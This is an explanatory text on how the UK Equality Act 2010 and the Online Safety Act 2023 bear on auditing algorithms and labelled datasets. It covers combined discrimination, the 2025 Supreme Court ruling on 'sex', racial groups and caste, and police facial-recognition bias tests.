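Section 14, the Act's unused provision on combinations of two characteristics, would fill a gap in direct discrimination claims. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to Black women but not to Black men or White women. The lender could deny race discrimination by pointing to its treatment of Black men, and sex discrimination by pointing to its treatment of White women. Under section 14, the claimant would compare herself with someone who shares neither characteristic, such as a White man, and would not have to prove race and sex discrimination separately.

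The text of the *Equality Act 2010* current to 22 April 2026 still marked section 14 as prospective (not yet in force), and Full Fact reported on 12 May that this had not changed. The government elected in 2024 promised to strengthen protection against dual discrimination, and told Full Fact in August 2025 that it was considering responses to a consultation on how to do so. It has not said whether it will use section 14 or write a new provision. The change would probably come through a draft Equality (Race and Disability) Bill, which the government had not published when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026.

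Bringing section 14 into force would help auditors less than they might expect. It covers only direct discrimination, so it would not reach a neutral rule that disadvantages Black women. It also allows a claim to combine only two characteristics, from a list that omits pregnancy and maternity as well as marriage and civil partnership. If a system failed young disabled Black women in particular, no single claim could fully describe the gap.

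## Sex and gender reassignment after the 2025 Supreme Court ruling

Sex and gender reassignment are separate protected characteristics, but many datasets have only one column for both, headed "gender". Until April 2025, it was also unclear whether the *Equality Act 2010* recognised a trans person's legal change of sex. In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, which it took to be a person's sex at birth.

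### The dispute

The case began with a 2018 Scottish law that set a target for women to hold half of the non-executive seats on public boards. The law defined "woman" to include trans women (people of male sex at birth who have the characteristic of gender reassignment) if they were living as women. For Women Scotland, a feminist campaign group, challenged the definition. In February 2022 the Inner House, the appeal division of Scotland's highest civil court, ruled that the Scottish Parliament had no power to redefine a protected characteristic.

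The Scottish Ministers then issued new guidance that adopted the Equality Act's definition of "woman" but counted a trans woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate. For Women Scotland challenged this guidance too, lost twice in the Scottish courts and appealed to the Supreme Court.

A gender recognition certificate changes an adult's legal gender under the Gender Recognition Act 2004. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) states that applicants must show that they have or have had gender dysphoria, have lived in their acquired gender for two years and intend to do so until death. According to figures the campaign group Sex Matters gave the court, 8,464 people had obtained a certificate by June 2024, compared with about 96,000 trans people in England and Wales and 20,000 in Scotland. The legal sex of trans people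 without a certificate was already their sex at birth, so the dispute directly concerned fewer than one trans person in ten.

Section 9(1) of the 2004 Act provides that a certificate changes a person's sex "for all purposes", but section 9(3) makes this subject to other legislation. The Equality Act does not expressly mention how a certificate affects the meaning of "sex", so the court had to decide whether the Act as a whole displaced the rule in section 9(1). It stressed that it was interpreting one statute, not settling the public argument about what a woman is.

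### The court's reasoning

All five justices agreed that the Act displaced the rule. In their view, Parliament did not need to say so expressly if any other meaning of "sex" would make the Act incoherent or unworkable.

The Supreme Court's plainest example was pregnancy, where the protection in sections 17 and 18 is for "a woman". A trans man, whose sex at birth was female, may be able to become pregnant. If a gender recognition certificate made him a man under the Act, he would lose this protection, while a pregnant trans man without a certificate would keep it. The Inner House had dealt with this by giving "woman" a biological meaning in the pregnancy sections and a wider one elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that approach, holding that the Act has one definition of "woman" and that people who have to obey it should not need to work out which meaning applies in each section.

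The court also considered how employers and service providers could follow the Act in practice. A gender recognition certificate is confidential and does not require any change in appearance. If a certificate changed a person's sex under the Act, an employer would owe different duties to two trans women it could not tell apart, and it could not ask either of them whether she had one. The group "women" would include some people born male and exclude some born female. The justices thought this would distort the data that public bodies collect for the public sector equality duty. It would also change who counts as a lesbian, since section 12 defines sexual orientation by reference to sex. A lesbian association with 25 or more members would have to admit trans women with certificates who were attracted to women.

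There were serious arguments against the biological reading. Lady Haldane, the first judge to hear the case, thought the wording of section 9 of the 2004 Act "could scarcely be clearer". Parliament knew about that Act when it passed the Equality Act, and referred to it there. The Supreme Court accepted that the exception for the armed forces would work on either reading. The biological reading also creates its own anomaly in equal pay. A claimant must point to a real colleague of the opposite sex, so under the ruling trans women with certificates can no longer claim by comparison with a higher-paid man, while trans men with certificates now can. The court replied that some trans people would be unable to claim on either reading.

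The EHRC had also believed that a gender recognition certificate changed a person's sex under the Act. But in April 2023 it wrote to the government listing eight areas, including data collection, in which a biological definition would make the law clearer. The court took the lack of clarity in these areas as a sign that the EHRC's interpretation had been wrong.

For the purposes of the Equality Act, a trans woman is a man and a trans man is a woman, with or without a gender recognition certificate. The Gender Recognition Act 2004 remains in force. According to the House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* (2026), a certificate still changes a person's sex for purposes where no other legislation conflicts, and leads to an amended birth certificate. An auditor who takes sex from official documents may therefore record an acquired gender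 for a few people. *Gender reassignment discrimination*, guidance from the workplace advisory body Acas, avoids this problem by describing biological sex as usually the sex on the *original* birth certificate.

### Who has the characteristic of gender reassignment

Section 11 of the *Equality Act 2010* recognises only men and women. Section 7 defines gender reassignment much more loosely. It covers anyone who proposes to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone all or part of a process of reassigning their sex by changing "physiological or other attributes of sex". Because of the word "other", the process need not involve hormones, surgery or a doctor.

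The EHRC expects the process of gender reassignment to involve fairly lasting changes, such as new pronouns and consistently dressing as the opposite sex. But a person who only proposes to make those changes already has the protected characteristic, perhaps before anyone else could notice. There is no minimum age, so a child of 12 who plans to transition has it. Trans men and trans women share the same characteristic because section 7 covers transition in either direction.

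Non-binary and gender-fluid people must meet the same test. In an EHRC example, a patient who is undergoing gender reassignment tells a GP practice that they are gender fluid and present as female on some days and male on others. If the receptionist starts to call the patient "it", this is likely to be direct discrimination. A non-binary person who is neither undergoing nor planning gender reassignment is outside section 7 and can claim only if they are discriminated against because someone thinks they are trans, for example if a bouncer turns them away for that reason. A group of men refused entry to a nightclub because they are wearing dresses for a stag party probably have no gender reassignment claim, since nobody is likely to think they are transitioning.

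The test for gender reassignment depends heavily on what a person intends. An annotator cannot tell a person's intentions from a photograph or a short post, so a label marking someone as having this characteristic has to come from that person.

### How a trans woman can claim

The court held that its reading would not deprive trans people of important protection. Discrimination law mainly asks why someone was treated badly, and a trans woman can be treated badly for at least three different reasons. Suppose that she joins a gym:

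- The manager cancels her membership on finding out that she is trans. She can claim gender reassignment discrimination and compare herself with a member who is not trans.
- The gym charges men more than women, and charges her the men's price because its records list her as male. She can claim sex discrimination as a man and compare herself with a woman.
- The manager assumes that she was born female and refuses her a place on a weightlifting course because he thinks women are too weak for it. She can claim sex discrimination as someone perceived to be a woman, and compare herself with a person whom he does not perceive as one.

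In the third case, she does not need to reveal her sex at birth. The Supreme Court gives the example of a trans woman who performs best in an interview for a sales job but loses it to a man because the manager thinks she is a biological woman. None of these claims depends on whether she has a gender recognition certificate.

Similarly, harassment only has to relate to a protected characteristic. If a colleague who does not know that a woman is trans makes sexual remarks about her clothes, she can complain of harassment related to sex without disclosing that she is trans. Trans people can also claim indirect discrimination under section 19A if a rule puts them at the same disadvantage as another group. For example, a train company that requires drivers to work shifts at any hour puts women at a disadvantage, because women do most childcare. A trans woman who cannot work those shifts because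 she looks after her children could also bring a claim, and the company would have to justify the rule.

The perception route matters for automated decisions because software may receive a title, a first name or a photograph, even though it doesn't form an impression of anyone. If a credit model takes points off applicants with the title "Ms", it treats a trans woman who uses that title less favourably for the same reason as any other woman. The judgment discusses human decision-makers, so applying it to a model modestly extends its reasoning. An auditor testing for this kind of discrimination needs to know what information the model received, but may not need to know anyone's sex at birth.

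### What a "gender" column holds

A column headed "gender" can contain four different kinds of information, and each helps with a different legal question.

| What the column records | Where it usually comes from | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex at birth** | An original birth certificate, or a question about sex registered at birth | Does the system disadvantage women or men, as the Act defines them? |
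| **Self-described gender** | A form that asks "What is your gender?" | Does the system treat people differently according to the gender they give? This only approximates a comparison by sex. |
| **Apparent gender** | Someone's judgment of a face, voice or name | Does the system treat people differently because of the sex others take them to be? |
| **Trans status** | A question on whether a person's gender differs from their sex at birth | Does the system disadvantage trans people? This only approximates the section 7 test. |

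A face dataset usually records apparent gender. Suppose annotators mark each of 10,000 photographs "male" or "female", and an auditor uses them to test a bank's face-matching software. If the software rejects more genuine customers marked "female", this is evidence that people who look like women get a worse service. It is also fair evidence about women in the legal sense, because the two groups mostly overlap. But the labels don't identify trans customers, some of whom will be marked "male" and some "female". Asking annotators to guess who is trans would produce labels based on stereotypes.

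Surveys usually record self-described gender. In an invented example, 10,000 honest benefit claimants are asked "What is your gender?" Half answer "woman" and half answer "man". The women include 25 trans women and the men include 25 trans men. A fraud model wrongly flags 4% of claimants who are not trans (199 in each group) and 20% of those who are (five in each group). The false positive rate is 4.1% for both women and men. Sorting claimants by sex at birth would give the same rates, because 25 people, five of them wrongly flagged, would move in each direction. Neither comparison shows that the model wrongly flags trans claimants five times as often as others.

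The survey should therefore ask about sex at birth and trans status separately. The Supreme Court's remarks on the public sector equality duty support this for public bodies, since it thought they could and must consider the needs of trans people separately from those of women. An optional question on gender identity would let non-binary people answer accurately, although the answer "non-binary" would not show their sex or whether section 7, on gender reassignment, covers them. Asking about gender recognition certificates would be intrusive and, since the ruling, would serve no purpose in testing for discrimination under the Act. Trans status, unlike sex, may be special category data.

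In a hate speech dataset, "gender" may be a target label, and the four meanings in the table don't apply to it directly. Annotators might use it both for a post that calls women too stupid to vote and for one that calls trans people disgusting. The first attack relates to sex and the second to gender reassignment, so an auditor using the Act's characteristics needs a label for each. The Online Safety Act 2023 also lists the two separately. If someone insults a trans woman as a "stupid woman" and also mocks her for transitioning, the codebook should tell annotators to apply both labels. They don't have to decide her sex, because a target label describes the attack.

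### How the EHRC and campaigners read the ruling

The EHRC has changed its position twice. Its 2011 code advised providers of separate services for men and women to treat trans people according to the gender in which they presented. In 2022 it advised that a gender recognition certificate changed a person's legal sex, but that providers could exclude trans people, including those with certificates, if this was proportionate. Its Services Code now follows the Supreme Court in treating sex as sex at birth, and adds that trans people are still protected from both gender reassignment and sex discrimination.

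The more contested part of the Services Code concerns single-sex services. According to *'Forced to live my life in fear'* (2026) by Good Law Project, a legal campaign group that opposes the Code, the EHRC's position is that a women's service that admits trans women must also admit other men, and that refusing them is "very likely" to be discrimination. This follows fairly naturally from the ruling, because if a trans woman is a man under the Act, a service that admits her is no longer limited to women and may struggle to justify excluding other men. But the Supreme Court was deciding what "sex" means, which doesn't settle whether every service of this kind is unlawful.

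Groups that welcomed the ruling regard it as a statement of what the law had always been. For Women Scotland (2025) emphasised the court's statement that the Act's terms for sex were always intended to have their biological meaning. Sex Matters argues in *References for Sex and the law* (2025) that the judgment took away nobody's rights and only clarified them. The court took a similar view of discrimination claims, and its reasoning covered some of the groups' practical concerns, such as whether a lesbian association could limit its membership. The argument that nobody lost rights is less convincing as a description of what changed for trans people in practice. Some had relied on official guidance that a gender recognition certificate changed their sex under the Act, and trans women with certificates lost, for example, the right to count as women towards the Scottish target for public boards.

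Opponents argue that the Services Code goes too far. The Good Law Project is supporting a challenge to it by two trans women, both of whom have gender recognition certificates, and Support After Rape & Sexual Violence Leeds, a women's service that has always admitted trans women. Under the Code, the service would have to either exclude trans women or admit all men. It believes that trans women need its help for the same reasons as other women, and says it can refer anyone who objects to sharing with them to another service. The two trans women fear that the Code will cause them to be outed when they use toilets or go into hospital. These accounts are evidence of how the Code affects people, but they don't establish that the EHRC has misread the Act.

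### Litigation in late 2026

An earlier High Court challenge concerned the interim update that the EHRC published nine days after the Supreme Court ruling. Mr Justice Swift dismissed it in February 2026 in *Good Law Project Limited v Commissioner for Equality and Human Rights* (2026). Michael Foran, a law professor at Oxford, reads the judgment as upholding the interim update in full. But the Good Law Project's *High Court rules on lawfulness of the EHRC's interim guidance* (2026) presents it as a decision that services may lawfully let trans women use women's facilities. In October the Court of Appeal agreed to hear three individuals' request for permission to appeal, if possible before the end of the year, according to the Good Law Project's *EHRC guidance* (2026). One judge suggested that the Services Code had superseded the interim update. The claimants disagree because their case is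 mainly about toilets at work, which the Services Code does not cover.

Other cases are about who may use particular services. *Members acting on all sides of Hampstead Health Ponds JR* (Crane, 2026) lists a two-day hearing in early November of Sex Matters' claim against the City of London Corporation over admission to the swimming ponds on Hampstead Heath. Harriet Haynes, a trans woman with a certificate, was due in court on 17 November to appeal against a ruling that women's pool competitions could lawfully exclude her, according to a freelance reporter's newsletter, *Fears of judicial bias ahead of court appeal to challenge trans exclusion* (Molly, 2026). There were no reports of a judgment in either case by early December. Some councils have also said they will resist the Services Code, and campaigners have begun legal action to make them comply, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: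 Councils resist EHRC single-sex guidance as legal challenges begin*.

None of these cases challenges the meaning of "sex" in the Act, which only the Supreme Court or Parliament could change. A case in Belfast comes closer, as the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland has asked the High Court there to consider whether a biological definition of sex is compatible with EU law, according to *We're in court fighting a 'biological' definition of sex* (2026) by the Good Law Project, which is taking part in the case. Northern Ireland has its own equality legislation, so a ruling against the biological definition would not itself change the Act. But a company that audits one system for the whole United Kingdom might then need to define its sex column differently for users in Belfast and Glasgow.

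## Race in the Act: colour, nationality, ethnic group and caste

Under section 9 of the *Equality Act 2010*, race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, and people who share any of these form a racial group. This definition is wider than the handful of broad groups usually recorded in a dataset column headed "race" or "ethnicity".

Nationality is a person's legal tie to a state, through birth or naturalisation. National origins concern the nation a person comes from, which may no longer exist or may never have been a state. The Services Code gives Czechoslovakia as an example of a nation that no longer exists, and treats the English, the Scots and the Welsh as having separate national origins. A Chinese woman who becomes a British citizen changes her nationality but keeps her Chinese national origins, and the Act covers both.

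Everyone therefore belongs to several racial groups at once. Under section 9(4), a racial group can also contain smaller ones. "Black Britons" combines colour with citizenship, and "South Asian" includes Indians, Pakistanis, Bangladeshis and Sri Lankans. A group can also consist of everyone outside another group. According to the EHRC, the courts have accepted that "non-UK nationals" share a racial characteristic.

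As with age bands, the choice of groups can hide a gap. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 12 of 100 creditworthy Bangladeshi applicants (12%), 28 of 700 creditworthy Indian applicants (4%) and 5% of everyone else. The rate for the two South Asian groups together is 40 in 800, also 5%, so an audit that combines them would find no gap. A Bangladeshi applicant could still bring a claim as a Bangladeshi.

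### How the courts identify an ethnic group

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set the test for an ethnic group in *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983), reproduced in the Sikh Missionary Society's *Sikh Ethnicity*. In 1978 Sewa Singh Mandla tried to enrol his son at a private school. The headmaster would not admit a boy who wore a turban, because it broke the uniform rules and because he wanted to run a Christian school. The Race Relations Act 1976 did not cover religion, so the family could win only if Sikhs were a racial group. Sikhs did not differ from other Punjabis in colour or nationality, so the case depended on the meaning of "ethnic origins" in the Act.

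The Court of Appeal had read "ethnic" as referring to characteristics that people inherit, and ruled against the family. Lord Fraser, who gave the main speech in the House of Lords, thought it absurd that Parliament could have wanted people to prove their biology in court. But he also rejected a recent dictionary definition under which a shared religion or language might be enough by itself. In his view an ethnic group must regard itself, and others must regard it, as a distinct community. Two characteristics are essential:

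- a long shared history, which the group sees as setting it apart and keeps alive in its memory
- a cultural tradition of its own, including family and social customs

Other characteristics help to show that a group is an ethnic group: a common geographical origin or common ancestors, a common language, a literature of its own, a religion different from that of its neighbours, and being a minority or an oppressed or dominant group. Lord Fraser thought that the Normans and the English they conquered might both have been ethnic groups. The Services Code mentions minorities and oppressed groups but not dominant ones.

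Sikhs met the test. Guru Nanak founded their community in the Punjab around the end of the fifteenth century, and it had since developed a distinct identity and a written language and had held political power for a time. The headmaster accepted that Sikhs would qualify if "ethnic" had this wider meaning. Lord Templeman took a slightly narrower view, requiring group descent, a geographical origin and a group history, and found that Sikhs had all three.

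People can be born into an ethnic group or join one. Lord Fraser would include someone who marries into a group, feels part of it and is accepted by its other members. He added that a person can discriminate on racial grounds through a completely mistaken belief about someone's race. An auditor therefore cannot determine someone's ethnic group from ancestry or a photograph. Asking people is better, but their answers show only how they see themselves, and the legal test also depends on how others see the group.

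The judgment also matters for automated checks on appearance. The headmaster argued in effect that Gurinder could follow the rule by taking off his turban. The law lords held that the question was whether he could do so consistently with Sikh customs, and that the school could not justify the rule by objecting to a sign of his ethnic origins. Identity software that rejects every photograph of a person with a covered head would raise the same problem, and checks on hairstyles may too. In June 2026 the minister Seema Malhotra said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Discrimination* (2026), that hairstyles worn because of cultural, family and social customs can fall within the Act's "very broad" definition of race.

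### Groups with one label or two

Lord Fraser drew support from a 1979 New Zealand case, *King-Ansell v Police*, about a man who had published a pamphlet inciting ill-will against Jews. The New Zealand Court of Appeal held that Jews there had common ethnic origins. The Services Code lists the groups that British courts have recognised: Sikhs, Jewish people, Romany Gypsies and European Roma, Irish Travellers, and Scottish Gypsies and Travellers. The list is not exhaustive.

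Muslims do not count as an ethnic group under *Mandla*, because they come from many peoples with different histories and a common religion is not enough. The Act protects them as Muslims under religion, whereas it protects Sikhs and Jewish people under both religion and race. A post that calls Jewish people greedy can therefore carry two target labels, while a post that calls Muslims violent usually carries one, unless it also insults a group such as Pakistanis. An audit that reports results for each characteristic will count many antisemitic posts under both religion and race. Better detection of antisemitism will therefore improve both results, while better detection of abuse of Muslims will usually improve only the result for religion.

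The difference also affects which claims people can bring. If a company's chatbot mocked a Sikh customer for his turban, he could claim harassment related to race, but a Muslim customer would have no equivalent claim, because the ban on harassment in services does not cover religion.

### Caste

The Services Code describes caste as a form of identity that people usually acquire by birth and that marriage within the group sustains. Section 9 does not name caste as part of race. In *Chandhok v Tirkey*, as Catherine Urquhart reported in *New Law Journal*, Ms Tirkey alleged that her employers had discriminated against her partly because of her low status in the caste system. An employment judge refused to strike out that part of her claim, and on 19 December 2014 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the refusal. Because this was a preliminary hearing, the appeal tribunal did not decide whether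 anyone had discriminated, but it established that "ethnic origins" can include caste in some cases.

Section 9(5) originally gave ministers a power to make caste an aspect of race, and in 2013 Parliament turned this power into a duty (Ford, 2018, *The Long and Winding Road of Caste Legislation in the UK*). No minister has carried it out. In July 2018, after a public consultation, the government announced that it would repeal the duty when a suitable bill came along, saying that *Tirkey* had made extra protection unnecessary. It also offered to support a test case that might lead the higher courts to confirm the ruling (Parallel Parliament, 2018, *Monday 23rd July 2018*).

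That offer points to the weakness of relying on *Tirkey*, which the higher courts are free to overrule. The ruling may also leave gaps. According to Law & Religion UK's *Outlawing caste discrimination*, the government claimed only that it covered many of the relevant facts about caste "in many of its forms". Humanists UK's *Caste discrimination* quotes the EHRC's criticism at the time that victims would continue to have limited protection. It also gives an estimate that between 50,000 and 200,000 people in the UK could be affected. The government's approach has the advantage that a claimant whose caste is related to their ethnic origins needs no new law. In December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Castes* (2025), Malhotra said the government elected in 2024 was still considering whether existing remedies were adequate.

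Ordinary ethnicity data would not reveal caste discrimination, because a manager and the employee he mistreats may both tick "Indian". A recruitment model could still detect caste from surnames that act as proxies for it. The problem is smaller for text, because annotators can apply the race label to a slur against a caste, with a note in the codebook that the legal position depends on the link to ethnic origins.

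### Migrants

Treating someone badly because they are not British is race discrimination, but treating them badly because of their immigration status may not be. The UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment in *Taiwo (Appellant) v Olaigbe and another (Respondents)* (2016) describes two Nigerian women, Ms Taiwo and Ms Onu, who came to Britain on domestic workers' visas. Ms Taiwo's employers took her passport, starved her and made her work most of her waking hours for minimal wages. Ms Onu worked 84 hours a week on average, and her employers threatened and abused her. Both won claims over pay and rest breaks, but they also sought compensation for race discrimination, which in Ms Taiwo's case would have covered her fear and distress.

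The court unanimously rejected the race claims. It found that the employers had abused the women because their visas left them dependent on their employers for the right to stay, not because they were Nigerian. Many other foreign nationals in Britain were not vulnerable in this way and would not have suffered the same abuse. Lady Hale noted that Parliament could have made immigration status a protected characteristic and had not done so.

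The women had argued that immigration status was inseparable from nationality. A rule that picks out exactly the same people as a protected characteristic counts as direct discrimination, even if it never names the characteristic. But immigration status is a "function of nationality", as the law firm Bristows puts it in *Immigration status is not indissociable from nationality* (2016), and is not inseparable from it. Irish citizens, for example, are not British but are not subject to immigration control.

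Auditors can use the distinction between nationality and immigration status to sort a model's inputs. A credit model that takes points off everyone who is not a British citizen uses nationality. One that takes points off applicants with temporary visas uses immigration status, so a direct discrimination claim would probably fail. An indirect claim might succeed. The indirect claim in *Taiwo* failed because the employers had not applied a general rule to all their workers, but a scoring model applies its rules to everyone, and only foreign nationals can lose points for a visa. The lender would then have to justify the practice.

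The same distinction makes "migrants" an awkward target label. A post attacking "foreigners" concerns nationality, while one attacking "people on student visas" concerns immigration status. "Immigrants", a target group in the hate speech test set HateCheck, is harder to classify. The word includes naturalised British citizens, and speakers often use it to mean people of a particular colour or origin. Auditors may have good reasons to test for this abuse, but the label alone does not show that a post concerns race as the Act defines it.

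### Ethnicity forms and legal groups

British organisations rarely collect data on race in the Act's terms. Most of their forms derive from the census, which in England and Wales in 2021 offered 19 ethnic categories under the headings Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. The census asked about religion and passports in separate questions. Many audits then merge the ethnic categories into Asian, Black and White. The table shows how this classifies some groups.

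| Group | Racial group under the Act? | Ethnic group question, 2021 census | Usual three-way label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sikhs** | Yes | No box of their own | Asian |
| **Jewish people** | Yes | No box of their own | Usually White |
| **Irish Travellers** | Yes | "Gypsy or Irish Traveller", under White | White |
| **Nigerian nationals** | Yes | No box for nationality | Usually Black |
| **Members of a caste** | If related to ethnic origins | No box | Usually Asian |
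| **Non-UK nationals** | Yes | No box for nationality | Any |
| **People of mixed ethnicity** | Yes | Several boxes under Mixed | Often none |
| **Muslims** | Not as Muslims | No box; religion question | Any |

The census question on religion would identify most Sikhs and Jewish people, but would miss those who regard themselves as ethnically Jewish and answer "no religion". An audit needs answers on both religion and ethnic group to find them, and may need to let people write in their own description.

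In November 2026, MPs called for "Black English" and "Asian English" options in the next census (Khan, 2026). The Act already recognises these groups, because section 9(4) allows colour and national origins to combine. The new options would give auditors data on them but make comparisons with older figures harder.

### The police facial search test

A 2025 test of police facial-search software used the three-way labels. Police forces search the Police National Database to identify people, often from CCTV or phone footage. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 facial searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. Cognitec's software returns a list of possible matches, which a trained operator and an investigating officer then check.

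The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The volunteers chose their own ethnicity and gender. To imitate the police database, NPL added about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White women and men.

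It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and lists only those that score above a threshold. A search for someone who is not in the database should return nobody, so any match it returns is a false positive. A false negative occurs when the person is in the database but the search does not return them.

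| | Volunteers | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | False positive rate, threshold 0.7 | False negative rate, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asian** | 98 | 4.0% | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| **Black** | 111 | 5.5% | 51.0% | 13.1% |
| **White** | 168 | 0.04% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| **Asian women** | 53 | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| **Asian men** | 45 | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| **Black women** | 60 | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
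| **Black men** | 51 | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| **White women** | 82 | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| **White men** | 86 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the groups barely differed. Gaps appeared once the laboratory set a threshold. At 0.8, the false positive rates for Asian and Black volunteers were both far above the rate for White volunteers. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference between Asian and Black volunteers was not. At 0.9, the software produced no false positives but missed more Black volunteers than White ones.

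A false positive harms the person wrongly returned from the custody database, who could become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the footage. The table sorts errors by the ethnicity of the person searched for, which is a reasonable guide because most of the people wrongly returned came from the same group as the person searched for. The laboratory also counted who was returned. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and White men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%.

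The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. That is true of each group's share of false matches, but Black women are still overrepresented. They account for about 1% of the arrests used in the weighting, and their share of false matches is roughly nine times their share of searches. White men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches.

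The police are subject to the public sector equality duty, and in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it in their use of live facial recognition. The Cognitec findings became public in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointed not to have heard about the bias earlier. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that the bias had been known about for over a year, and that forces had argued successfully against a measure that reduced the bias because the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

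The Home Office has bought a replacement from the company Idemia. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers and labels, the new software made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. At a much stricter threshold it missed 7.5% of Black, 4.8% of White and 2.6% of Asian volunteers. The test photographs were generally good quality, so the error-free results may not hold for blurred CCTV images.

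### What the three labels can show

Asian, Black and White are crude labels, but each can be a racial group under section 9(4). They suit this test fairly well because face software works from appearance, so colour is the aspect of race most likely to affect it. The Cognitec results are strong evidence that the software works differently for people of different colours, and they could support an indirect discrimination claim if false matches led to worse treatment. The laboratory did not test the officers' checks, which may remove many of the errors.

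The broad labels can mislead even about colour. The 5.5% false positive rate mostly reflects errors involving women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. This matters if a Black man relies on the 5.5% figure in an indirect discrimination claim, because he has to show that the practice put him personally at a disadvantage.

The test provides much less information about ethnic groups. The "Asian" volunteers included people who described themselves as Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi, and the laboratory published no separate results for them. It did not identify Sikhs, so it could not test whether a turban affects the matching. Its tables also place W3, a code police forces normally use for Gypsies and Irish Travellers, within the White group. A low average error rate for the whole group could hide a high rate in such a small part of it.

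Finer labels would need more volunteers, since splitting the 98 Asian volunteers into four equal groups would leave only about 25 in each. The laboratory recruited 24 volunteers from the Mixed and Other categories but published no error rates for them. Together, these categories make up about 5% of the population of England and Wales, more than the 4% who are Black.

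## The Online Safety Act's six characteristics for content moderation

Companies that moderate posts and comments mostly need labels for text, rather than for people as in the police test. The Online Safety Act 2023 lists six characteristics that suit this purpose better. The Act regulates search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people see content posted by other users. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

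The Online Safety Act also covers companies that the Equality Act may not reach. It applies to services with links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users, wherever the provider is established. A social network based in Dublin must follow the Online Safety Act in what it shows to British children, even if its users in Britain have no Equality Act claim over the service.

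### Content that is harmful to children

Section 62, headed *Priority content that is harmful to children*, lists the six characteristics: race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender reassignment. Subsection (2) covers abusive content that targets any of them, and subsection (3) covers content that incites hatred against people who have them. Other subsections cover harms such as bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts.

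Priority content need not be illegal. According to Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), user-to-user services that children are likely to use must protect children in the age groups they judge to be at risk from it. They may still let adults share it. The rule is stricter for "primary priority content", such as pornography and posts that encourage suicide. These services must have systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it.

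An auditor therefore cannot treat removal as the only correct outcome. Suppose a platform leaves up a post that insults Hindus but hides it from users under 18. A test that counts only removals would record a miss, although the platform has done what section 62 is meant to achieve. A better false negative rate would measure the share of abusive posts that a child's account can see. The matching false positive is a harmless post that a child cannot see, such as a gay teenager's description of being bullied.

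The same six characteristics appear in the Act's "user empowerment" duties, which require the largest services (Category 1) to offer adults tools to reduce the abuse they see. In a roadmap last updated in July 2026, Ofcom (2023) reported that it had published the register of these services and begun consulting on the duties, with final policy due by mid-2027. An error in a label could then also affect what adults see.

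### The definitions compared

Ofcom notes that the characteristics in section 62 are similar to some in the Equality Act but are not defined identically, so it does not assume they mean the same thing.

| | Equality Act 2010 | Section 62 | Effect on a moderation label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disability** | Impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on day-to-day activities | Any physical or mental impairment | Severity and duration no longer matter |
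| **Gender reassignment** | Proposing to undergo, undergoing or having undergone a process of reassigning sex | Same test | Almost none |
| **Race** | Includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins | Same list | Almost none |
| **Religion or belief** | Religion, philosophical belief, or the lack of either | Religion or lack of religion | Attacks on philosophical beliefs drop out |
| **Sex** | Sex at birth | No definition | Little, because the label describes the attack |
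| **Sexual orientation** | Towards the same sex, the opposite sex or either | No definition | Can include asexual people |
| **Age** | Protected | Not listed | No target label |
| **Marriage and civil partnership** | Protected at work | Not listed | No target label |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | Protected | Not listed | Some attacks may fall under sex |

The disability label is much easier to apply under section 62 of the Online Safety Act, which covers "any physical or mental impairment", than under the Equality Act. A post that mocks people with bad backs, a doubtful case under the Equality Act, clearly concerns disability under section 62, as does a post that mocks someone with a broken leg that will heal within months. The regulations that exclude addiction from the Equality Act do not apply to the Online Safety Act, so a post calling alcoholics worthless probably targets disability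 too. Judges in England and Wales already used the same wording when sentencing hate crimes, and section 62 is closer to that law than to the Equality Act.

Annotators still have to decide what counts as an impairment. Insults about weight are hard to classify because being fat is not in itself an impairment, although it may result from or lead to one. Words such as "psycho" are also hard to classify because people use them about anyone who annoys them. A codebook needs a rule for each case, which the statute does not provide.

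The religion characteristic is narrower than in the Equality Act because it leaves out philosophical belief. Atheists are still covered because religion includes the lack of it, and attacks on humanists will usually count for the same reason, but ethical vegans are not. The change matters most in arguments about sex and gender. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the belief that people cannot change sex is a protected philosophical belief. If users abuse a woman for holding it, section 62 has no label for belief, although "sex" will apply if they also demean her as a woman. By contrast, "gender reassignment" covers abuse of a trans woman for being trans. An auditor who wants to know how a platform treats both sides of this argument needs to add a label for belief.

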